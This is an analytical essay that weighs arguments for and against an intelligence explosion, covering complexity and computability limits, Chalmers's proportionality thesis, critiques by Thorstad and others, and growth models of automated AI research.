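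Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need never fear running out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go, which Myhrvold gave as examples of what AI had already achieved, are hard in the same way. The reply is fair, although the hardness results are about boards of unlimited size and don't directly apply to the boards people use.

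Small differences also accumulate over long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Two workers with error rates of 1% and 0.5% per step would be hard to tell apart on single steps, but the first would complete the project about 37% of the time and the second about 61%.

Step 7 doesn't account for people copying software. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, points out that there are perhaps a few thousand very strong human chess players, but millions of computers that can run the best chess programs. If human-level AI were copied as widely, the total effect could be enormous even if no single system were more intelligent than a person.

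These replies defend the claim that AI will have large effects, but most of them give little support to the amplification premise. A system could win every competition with humans while being only slightly more capable, whereas Chalmers requires AI++ to be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Gwern's figures for animal brains are more relevant to that comparison. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, some 1,200 times as many. Gwern thinks each added neuron brought diminishing returns, which is plausible. Yet a roughly thousandfold increase, along with whatever changes in organisation came with it, was enough to produce the gap between mice and humans that Chalmers uses to define superintelligence. Organisation clearly matters a lot, since elephants have about 267 billion neurons, and a second thousandfold increase might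 not achieve as much as the first. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that intelligence always grows as slowly as n does when the computation required is 2ⁿ.

### Humans face the same limits

If P≠NP limits machines, it plausibly limits human designers too, as Aaronson points out. Brains might escape this limit if they have physical resources that ordinary computers lack. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed proposals for solving NP-complete problems efficiently with physical processes, including soap bubbles, protein folding and quantum computers, and did not believe any would work. If he is right, it would be surprising for the brain to be an exception. Human mathematicians also don't behave as if they had a fast general method. Aaronson calls human mathematics "an extremely hit-or-miss business", which relies on heuristics from biological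 evolution and from a few thousand years of mathematical ideas.

People have designed AI systems despite whatever limits P≠NP imposes on human designers, so those limits alone can't explain why a better designer would fail where people succeeded. A critic also has to argue that the next step is much harder than the steps people have already taken, and that better heuristics would not overcome the added difficulty.

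P=NP would not guarantee an explosion either. Aaronson notes that the P versus NP question concerns only creative work whose results a computer program can quickly check. A fast algorithm for NP problems could find a great symphony if we had a program that recognised great symphonies. It could likewise find a more intelligent AI if we had a quick test for greater intelligence. If the only reliable test is to train each candidate and watch it work for months, the algorithm would not find one quickly.

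### Naam's N² argument

The writer Ramez Naam explicitly connected complexity to AI design in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, starting from computational chemistry. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the number of particles, N. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows like N².

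Naam then supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence of level N also grows as N². He wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Each generation would be less intelligent than the last, so there would be no explosion.

The 70% figure seems to come from assuming that a designer of intelligence C can do C units of work, which is enough to design an intelligence of √C. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI can design an intelligence of √2 ≈ 1.41, about 70% of its own. But by this formula the team could have designed only an intelligence of 1, and Naam says it designed one of 2. Gwern adds that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

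In a follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam used a more careful model. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create a system with an intelligence of 2. If creating an intelligence of N takes N² units of work, that designer can do 4 units. A designer of intelligence C can do 4C units, and so can create an intelligence of 2√C. The AI at level 2 can therefore design one at 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than itself.

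The table extends this simple model to other costs, always on the assumption that the team at level 1 can just reach level 2:

| Cost of designing level N | Successive generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2, 4, 8, 16, … | none |
| N² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, … | 4 |
| N³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79, … | 2.83 |
| 2ᴺ | 2, 3, 3.58, 3.84, … | 4 |

Naam similarly concluded, from a spreadsheet by his reader Paul Baumbart, that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. The row for N² is another example of the problem in Chalmers's discussion of proportionality, where each designer is better than the last but the gains shrink.

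The row for 2ᴺ is more surprising, because exponential difficulty has the same limit as N² here and the systems approach it faster. This happens because 2ᴺ and N² are equal at levels 2 and 4, and 2ᴺ is smaller in between. In Naam's graph the exponential curve comes last, so his constants were presumably different. Exponential difficulty is sure to exceed polynomial difficulty only once N is large enough, and the systems may level off before then.

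The limits also depend on two assumptions that have nothing to do with complexity. Each designer starts again from nothing, and each gets the same working time and the same hardware. Suppose instead that each system builds on the research that earlier designers have already done. Let N² be the total research needed to reach level N, and let researchers at level N do 4N units of research per period, where a period is the time the human team took. Then:

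- d(N²)/dt = 4N (research accumulates at a rate proportional to intelligence);
- 2N × dN/dt = 4N (by the chain rule);
- so dN/dt = 2.

Intelligence now grows by two levels per period with no ceiling, starting at 2 and reaching 100 after 49 periods. If each period lasts as long as the human team needed, and that was ten years, reaching level 100 would take 490 years, which is too slow to be an explosion.

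More generally, if the total research needed for level N is Nᵖ, the growth rate is proportional to N²⁻ᵖ. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the kinds of growth that such equations produce. Growth is exponential when p = 1, because the rate is then proportional to N itself. It is faster than exponential when p is less than 1, quadratic when p = 1.5, linear when p = 2, and slower than linear when p is greater than 2. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on p, whose value Naam assumed.

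Hardware also changes the result. Suppose AI systems get 10,000 times as much computing power and can use it all for research. If the computation needed to reach level N grows as N², they can reach a level 100 times as high in the same time. If it grows as 2ᴺ, they gain only about 13 levels. Naam's model included hardware that the AI designs for itself but left out the general improvement in chips over time.

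Hertling agreed with Naam that AI would not become superintelligent within days or weeks, but partly for a different reason. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one at a time. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, one round takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. This calculation doesn't depend on any problem's complexity class. Hertling also assumed that Moore's law would continue, so that ten years later the same AI would need only 100 computers. The original 10,000 machines could then test 100 ideas at a time, and a round would take five days.

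Naam did not prove that designing intelligence is an N² problem, and complexity theory does not establish it. He relied on an analogy with chemistry, and one of his examples was protein folding, which he considered exponentially difficult in certain important cases. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, has since predicted the structures of a great many proteins accurately by learning from known ones. This weakens the analogy, because biologists can get most of the answers they want even if the general problem is as hard as Naam thought.

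In Naam's model, a cost of N² prevents an explosion. But N² is a polynomial, so complexity theorists would class a problem with that cost as efficiently solvable, and an algorithm could still take N² steps even if P=NP. Conversely, P≠NP does not imply that the cost of designing minds is exponential. An explosion depends on whether the research needed for the next improvement grows faster than the ability to do research, not on whether P=NP.

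Complexity can therefore threaten the amplification premise only through a claim about how hard it is to design minds. Such a claim could well be true, and it would directly contradict the proportionality thesis. But no known theorem establishes it, so its supporters would have to argue from evidence about AI research, such as measured returns to research effort.

### Limits from computability

Computability theory is the study of which problems a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory. Its standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, and there are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which requires determining, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could solve some of these problems.

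Selmer Bringsjord objects to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing one. If AI begins at the Turing level, he argues, no series of designs can take it to AI++, so one of Chalmers's premises must be false. He also argues that humans are super-Turing and AI is not, so AI will never even reach the human level.

Chalmers makes two replies to the first argument. One is that mice and Einstein could belong to the same computational class, so AI++ does not have to be super-Turing. This reply seems decisive, because a system could be far better than any human at science, strategy and programming without solving the halting problem. As far as anyone knows, humans can't solve it in general either.

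He also replies that the theorem covers only what a machine can create with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an ordinary AI could observe and manipulate them. It might send a factory a computable series of instructions for building a super-Turing machine out of those processes.

Chalmers responds to the second argument that there is little reason to believe humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord has defended that view elsewhere with arguments based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but Chalmers thinks these arguments fail. Even if humans are super-Turing, some natural process in us must make that possible, and engineers could presumably use it in machines too.

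Yampolskiy reports a related argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who holds that cognitive systems form an infinite hierarchy and that a class of questions called Σ₂ is an upper bound on human-level intelligence. Σ₂ contains all questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition for any particular x and y. An example is whether a given program has an input on which it runs forever. No Turing machine can answer all of these questions.

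An upper bound this high does little to limit AI, because every ordinary program is far below it, including any that might be more intelligent than humans. Wiedermann concludes that machines won't in practice reach the higher levels of the hierarchy, because they would need information that nobody can compute. But he also expects future machines to be much faster and more reliable than humans at solving the problems humans can solve. Chalmers wouldn't count the speed as intelligence, but a machine that made far fewer mistakes than any human in every field could easily qualify as AI+.

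Yampolskiy's survey also includes a result by Matt Mahoney about how much information a program can gain by improving itself. Mahoney defined a self-improving program as one that writes a better version of itself, which writes a better version again, and so on. He proved that the nth version contains at most about log n more information than the first. Anyone who has the first program and knows n can recreate the nth version by running the series, so the only extra information is n itself, which takes about 20 bits to write down when n is a million.

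This limit is less severe than it looks, because information in this sense is not ability. A short program that is given the rules of chess and learns by playing against itself can become very strong, although the rules and the program determine everything it learns. (Any random choices it makes would add information, but little of it would be useful.) Mahoney's result also applies only to a program that runs in isolation. A system that reads, performs experiments or receives new data from its users can gain as much information as these sources provide.

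Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, he argues, then the rewriting was part of a solution, and the program could solve the problem all along. This argument works only if "can solve" includes "can solve after becoming a different program". In that sense, a child who will later study medicine can already perform surgery. Yampolskiy also thinks we are probably very far below the known upper limits, and that a system approaching them would still look superintelligent to us.

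### Is human-level AI itself out of reach?

A more recent argument from complexity concerns an earlier stage, the creation of human-like AI. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that creating such AI by learning from data is intractable. In their set-up, a learner receives examples of how people behave in various situations. It must find a program of limited length whose behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than it would be by chance. They argue that no efficient method can do this in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

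Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are distributed. Learning is intractable if the data can follow any pattern, since some patterns look random to every efficient learner. Human behaviour, however, is highly structured. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that this structure doesn't make learning tractable. They would also have to account for how real learning systems pick up some patterns better than others.

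Guerzhoy's objection resembles the reply to step 1 of Gwern's reconstruction, that a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases we care about. But even if van Rooij and her colleagues were right, their theorem would count against the equivalence premise, and only for AI built by learning from examples of human behaviour. The extension and amplification premises are conditional on AI and AI+ existing, so a proof that one way of building AI is infeasible would not affect them.

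## Does greater intelligence bring a proportionate gain in designing AI?

Since no theorem in complexity theory rules out the proportionality thesis, its supporters and critics have to argue from what we know about minds and research. Chalmers discusses three structural obstacles, which could prevent an explosion even if everyone involved were trying to cause one. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level. Humans might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, which he calls a failure of takeoff. Returns might also diminish, so that each generation gains less than the one before. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the three, but that an explosion is more likely to fail because people or AI systems decide against it.

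### A limit close to the human level

Chalmers answers the first obstacle in his defence of the extension premise, where he argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped exactly at the upper limit of intelligence. This is a strong argument against the view that humans are already at that limit, because evolution had to produce a brain that fits through the birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and sends its signals along slow nerve fibres, and engineers face none of these restrictions.

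The answer is weaker as a defence of superintelligence, because it leaves open how far above human intelligence the limit is. A limit somewhat above the most intelligent human would allow AI+ but rule out AI++. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

Hutter points out that the limit on intelligence depends on the world an agent has to deal with. In a world of only noughts and crosses, perfect play would be easy to reach and extra speed would not improve on it. The real world is far richer, perhaps without limit. He still can't rule out that humans are close to the best possible at achieving their goals, since behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given what people really wanted. He doubts it, which seems right, because people often miss better ways to reach goals they certainly have. For example,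 chess players who want to win miss better moves that a program finds.

### Failure of takeoff

Chalmers replies to the second obstacle that the reasons for expecting AI and AI+ also suggest that humans can create systems that exceed them in certain capacities, such as programming ability. He hardly needs this reply to defend the amplification premise, which supposes that AI+ already exists. If people built AI+, they have already created something more intelligent than themselves.

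The obstacle can return a generation later, because AI+ might be unable to do what its creators did. For example, programmers have long been able to write chess programs that play better than they do, but no explosion in chess ability followed, because playing chess well doesn't help a program write a better one. A chain of improvements starts only if the new system is better than its designer at designing such systems.

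### Turing and the average human

Chalmers answers the objection about diminishing returns more directly by saying he expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of well over 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design "nothing of importance".

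Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment in the history of computing, while the thesis has to hold through many generations of improvement. He adds that the moment was favourable, because Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

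Chalmers could avoid the last objection by dropping intelligence and talking only about design ability. Thorstad replies that the Turing example then fails for two reasons. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and it is far from obvious that Turing was only slightly better than an average person at designing computers. His success might be evidence that he was enormously better.

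These objections seem right, and there is a further problem with comparing something to nothing. Suppose that designing a computer requires 105 points of ability, and that two people have 100 and 110. Only the second can design one, so a 10% difference in ability produces an infinite ratio between their results. The ratio is infinite only because the threshold lies between them, so we can't infer from it what someone with another 10%, or 121 points, could do. Better evidence would come from comparing good AI researchers with slightly better ones and measuring the systems they produced.

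### Climbing and leaping

Designers might also get stuck at a local maximum, though Chalmers thinks the number of ways a design can vary makes this unlikely. If a design had 100 independent features, each with an even chance of already being at its best setting, the chance that none could be improved would be less than one in 10³⁰.

Real features aren't independent, and engineers don't start from random designs. They have usually made the obvious improvements already, so further improvements may be rare. If one possible change in a thousand helps and each takes a week to test, finding a helpful one by testing them one at a time would take about 19 years on average, even though the design isn't at a local maximum.

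Chalmers adds that designers can leap to quite different kinds of system, as AI researchers arguably did when they switched from LSTMs to Transformers. But a designer can leap only to a design it has some reason to think will work, and that reason often comes from experiments. Chalmers allows that some designs may be out of reach by climbing or leaping. He compares them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. He still thinks the two methods can take us far beyond ordinary human abilities. That is plausible, but it concerns how far designers can eventually get, and the thesis also requires that the gains not shrink along the way.

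### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. His target is the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- **The burden of proof.** Sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
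- **Harder ideas.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work.
- **Bottlenecks.** One part of the process that resists improvement can hold back the whole.
- **Physical constraints.** Growth eventually runs into limited resources and the laws of physics.
- **Sublinear gains.** Huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance.

The first reason depends on how unusual accelerating growth is. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted population growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and forecasters expect it to level off. Hutter, however, cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after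 it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Large accelerations have therefore happened before, so another would be less extraordinary, but neither of the earlier ones took place within a few years.

How much evidence we should demand also depends on the speed of the explosion. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He uses this to explain why most writers have faster than exponential growth in mind. But Chalmers requires superintelligence only within decades of AI+, so this rate would be more than enough for his argument.

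The claim that ideas get harder to find bears most directly on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. He adds that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it would affect artificial researchers too. He seems right about that, but progress need not slow down, because more capable researchers might improve faster than the problems get harder. We can only find out which happens by measuring.

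To illustrate bottlenecks, Thorstad says that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes can be sped up and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Strictly, this is true if those processes take up nine-tenths of the running time. The limit applies to a fixed algorithm, and a cleverer designer might find one that doesn't need the slow process. It also concerns speed, which Chalmers doesn't count as intelligence. The argument is stronger when the bottleneck is an experiment or a factory, since an algorithm can't easily do without those.

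Thorstad's physical constraints come from computer chips. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces more heat, and new factories cost billions. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but thinks foreseeable supplies of energy are enough for many generations of AI+. Neither shows whether progress would reach AI++ before these limits stopped it.

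Thorstad's evidence for sublinear gains includes a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

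The transistor example is a convincing reply to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware. The survey is less convincing, because whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, such as Elo ratings in chess. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest measures that do grow exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now an obvious candidate. But developers achieved that growth with rapidly increasing computing power and larger research budgets, so it doesn't show that better designers produce proportionately better designs. Thorstad's survey doesn't show the opposite either, since it relates performance to hardware and provides little evidence about the ability of the people designing the systems.

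### Bostrom's model

Thorstad also criticises a defence of the explosion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's model is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, the result depends on how recalcitrance changes:

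- If it falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it rises in proportion to I, growth is roughly linear.

In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from the equation dI/dt = (c + I) × I, where c is the constant effort of outside researchers. Multiplying by I represents falling recalcitrance, meaning that the system becomes easier to improve as its intelligence grows. The figures also assume that the system starts by contributing as much effort as the outsiders (I = c), and that the outsiders working alone would double its intelligence every 18 months.

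The example therefore depends on recalcitrance falling as the system improves. Bostrom infers this from the history of computing. If systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each further unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that intelligence didn't double whenever hardware did, and that the effort that went into improving chips grew enormously. With these corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This is a good objection to Bostrom's example, though it leaves open how recalcitrant AI software is.

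Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Researchers could refine the first brain emulations, train systems on more material (such as the whole Library of Congress) or run them on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would all help but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue until superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold and start improving its own reasoning. Thorstad says that without evidence, these suggestions only restate the hope of an explosion.

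Most of this is fair, but one of Thorstad's arguments is weak. He doubts that reading the Library of Congress would help much, because humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. But no one person has read it all, and a system that had could combine ideas from fields whose experts never meet. Anson Ho's view that better training data explains a large share of recent AI progress also suggests that this kind of improvement matters, even if it doesn't produce superintelligence quickly.

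### Improvement through algorithms alone

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses Bostrom's model to argue against an intelligence explosion. He concentrates on prediction, since any intelligent system has to predict the results of its actions. He argues that if prediction is highly recalcitrant (hard to improve), a system can't make itself much more intelligent on its own.

He treats prediction as Bayesian inference. The system starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data. It then raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the data likely and lowers the others. On this account, a system can improve its predictions in only four ways, and Benthall sees an obstacle to each:

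| Way to improve | Benthall's obstacle |
|---|---|
| Calculate more accurately | No calculation is better than a perfect one |
| Calculate faster | The hardware sets a maximum speed |
| Start from a better prior | Without data, a system has no intelligent way to choose one |
| Get better data | This depends on the outside world |

He concludes that purely algorithmic self-improvement is severely limited, and that a system would mainly need more hardware and data.

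The obstacles to accuracy and speed are upper limits, and Benthall gives no reason to think that systems are near them. Perfect Bayesian inference usually requires far too much computation. With only 100 yes-or-no questions about the world, a system would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, so real systems use approximations that better algorithms could improve. Hardware limits the number of operations per second, but a better algorithm needs fewer operations. Developers have been improving training efficiency severalfold each year, which would be impossible if they were close to the limit.

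The argument about priors is true by definition for an ideal reasoner but much less relevant to an AI designer. A designer can study thousands of past problems, notice which patterns tend to occur, and build a successor that expects them from the start. Designers do something like this when they choose a neural network's architecture.

The need for data is the most convincing obstacle. A system cannot work out the result of a medical trial that nobody has run, however long it thinks. But in some fields a system can produce useful data for itself, by playing games, checking proofs or running programs, and much of AI research consists of running programs.

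Benthall accepts that his argument isn't decisive. He also targets a narrower claim than Chalmers's premise, which allows AI+ to buy hardware, collect data and run experiments like any other designer.

### Do better researchers discover proportionately more?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to choose which hypothesis to test next. Intelligence, β, is a number between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the fraction of hypotheses that are any good. The chance of success on each test is therefore

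β + (1 − β)r.

If half of the hypotheses are good, a researcher with β = 0.9 makes discoveries only 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The advantage rises to 4.8 times if a tenth are good, and to 8.3 times if one in a hundred is good. As good hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the researchers' intelligence, but can never exceed it.

A proportionate gain is therefore the best case in this model, and researchers come close to it only when good ideas are very rare. This slightly complicates Thorstad's argument about fishing, because as good ideas run out, everyone discovers less, but intelligence matters more relative to luck.

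Luuk's simulations also show how testing can limit progress. A researcher with perfect judgement finished in 9.4 units of time on average when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took 100. The second simulation used a somewhat different problem, but most of the extra time comes from waiting for results.

The ceiling on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In his model, researchers choose from a given list of hypotheses, and each test takes the same time whoever runs it. A real researcher might think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, or design one experiment that replaces ten. The model is better evidence about how much slow tests delay discovery than about the maximum benefit of intelligence. It also measures the speed of discovery, whereas the proportionality thesis concerns how intelligent the resulting systems are.

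### Why designing AI might differ from teaching

The "teaching explosion" fails if better teachers don't train proportionately better teachers. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the brain might cause diminishing returns in teaching, and that AI design could differ in this respect. AI design does seem to differ from teaching in several relevant ways.

Teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have, while AI designers can change the architecture or add computing power. Each pupil also starts almost from nothing, so teachers spend much of their effort passing on what earlier generations knew. A new AI system can start with all of its predecessor's code and data, and developers can copy it as often as they like. A designer can also build something that learns what the designer doesn't know, as chess programmers do. Good teachers sometimes manage this too, but with much less control.

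Distillation is closer to teaching, because the smaller model usually ends up slightly worse than the one it learns from. A chain of systems made only by distillation would be unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion.

Because of these differences, some of the reasons for expecting a teaching explosion to stall don't apply to AI. Showing that greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in designing AI would still take evidence from AI research.

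### What speed and numbers could do instead

Chalmers argues that even if the proportionality thesis is false and intelligence levels off not far above the human level, large numbers of very fast AI+ systems would still be close to a superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, list more advantages of digital minds. Such minds could have more computing resources than a brain, communicate faster internally and carry out far more sequential steps in a given time. People could copy and edit them, copies could share goals, and designers could make them more rational than humans.

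These are mostly advantages of digital minds over biological ones, so they bring a gain only once, when digital minds take over the research. Later generations will already be digital. Editing is an exception, because each generation can edit the next, but this leaves open whether the edits keep bringing equal gains, which is the question the proportionality thesis was meant to settle.

Hutter asks whether greater speed amounts to greater intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran twice as fast, its members would notice no difference and would make the same decisions. If only one agent ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation, and its decisions should improve. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

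This makes Chalmers's definitions harder to apply. He measures intelligence by behaviour, but also stipulates that speed alone doesn't increase it. A chess program on a faster computer can search further before its time runs out, so it plays better moves. It has become more intelligent judged by its moves, although nobody has changed the program. Chalmers agrees with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, and then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

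Extra time helps a mind only with problems it could eventually solve. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and a dog that thought a million times as fast still wouldn't learn algebra. The fallback is more plausible for systems at or above the human level, because people working together developed modern science over a few centuries without any great change in their brains.

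Adding more minds is a less reliable way to increase intelligence than making minds faster. Hutter thinks a larger society could make more inventions each year, and that one might even regard it as a single, more intelligent organism, as people sometimes do with ant colonies. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part in them. He also thinks an explosion is implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve.

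The total effect could still be enormous. Ten thousand AI researchers working fifty times as fast as people would do 500,000 years of work in each calendar year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. The size of the effect depends on how much of the research is thinking. If every idea needed a three-month experiment and built on the result of the last one, even this workforce could complete only four rounds a year.

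Such a workforce wouldn't be AI++ as Chalmers defines it, but it might be able to design AI++. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. That would be possible even if no researcher became more intelligent, as long as the number and speed of the researchers grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

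## Would diminishing returns or scarce compute stop AI research from speeding itself up?

Once AI systems do AI research, every improvement in software adds to the research workforce, but it may also make the next improvement harder to find. Economists have a growth model for working out which effect is stronger. Most writers apply it to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives further progress while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed.

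### The growth model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the level of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into improving it. (The authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate achieved by a team of constant size to 71% of what it was, because 2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71. If β is 2, the rate falls to a quarter. The exponent λ measures the benefit of adding effort. Doubling the team doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some members duplicate each other's work.

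The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. Take λ = 1 and r = 2, which makes β 0.5. After A has doubled, each researcher contributes 71% as much percentage growth as before, but there are twice as many researchers. Software therefore grows 1.41 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into 3.4 years.

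With r = 0.5, β is 2. After each doubling, a researcher contributes a quarter as much as before. There are twice as many researchers, so the growth rate halves and the next doubling takes twice as long. At r = 1, the increase in researchers exactly offsets the fall in what each contributes, so every doubling takes the same time.

Two earlier calculations are special cases of this model. Solomonoff's equations have β = 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find, which is why their solutions reach infinity so readily. Naam assumes that designing an intelligence of level N takes N² units of research. In the version where research accumulates, this is the case r = 0.5.

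### Does Chalmers need r to be above 1?

Chalmers's argument requires each generation of AI designers to improve on the last by a fixed proportion, such as 10%. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential and r = 1. An r above 1 is a stronger condition, because each 10% improvement must take less time than the one before.

When r is below 1, every generation still arrives. With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, for example, each takes 10% longer than the one before. A eventually passes every level in this model, even when r is very small, whereas with the shrinking gains that McDermott described, the series never gets past a certain level.

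Whether superintelligence comes soon then depends on the starting pace as well as on r. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation took that long, and λ were 1, a hundredfold improvement in software would take the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a hundredfold improvement |
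|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 37 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.2 years |

Crossing r = 1 determines whether growth speeds up for ever, but it makes surprisingly little difference to how long a hundredfold improvement takes. At r = 0.8, that improvement would still take only a little over four years, and even the 37 years at r = 0.5 would fit Chalmers's "within decades". The starting pace is uncertain, however, because developers achieved the present pace while adding computing power and staff every year.

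The table is about software, and A does not measure intelligence. A hundredfold rise in A might mean only that the same computers can run a hundred times as many copies of the same researcher. Chan and colleagues discuss two ways of measuring A. If it measures how efficiently a system runs, the number of artificial researchers rises in proportion to A, as the model requires. If it measures how little compute developers need to train a system of given capability, a higher A means more capable systems, and the model then needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". So even a value of r well above 1 would not establish the amplification premise.

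### How researchers estimate r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months while the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known historical evidence. It covers fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, keeping up the same rate of progress in these fields has taken substantially more research labour over time. This is good evidence that β is above zero, and it supports Thorstad's claim about harder ideas. But growth slows under full automation only if β is greater than λ, and ideas can get harder to find without β being that large. Artificial researchers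 could multiply whenever chips improved, which human chip designers did not.

Bloom and colleagues also measured research input in money, which buys equipment as well as labour. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, so the relevant r is lower than one that counts every input, as Chan and colleagues point out.

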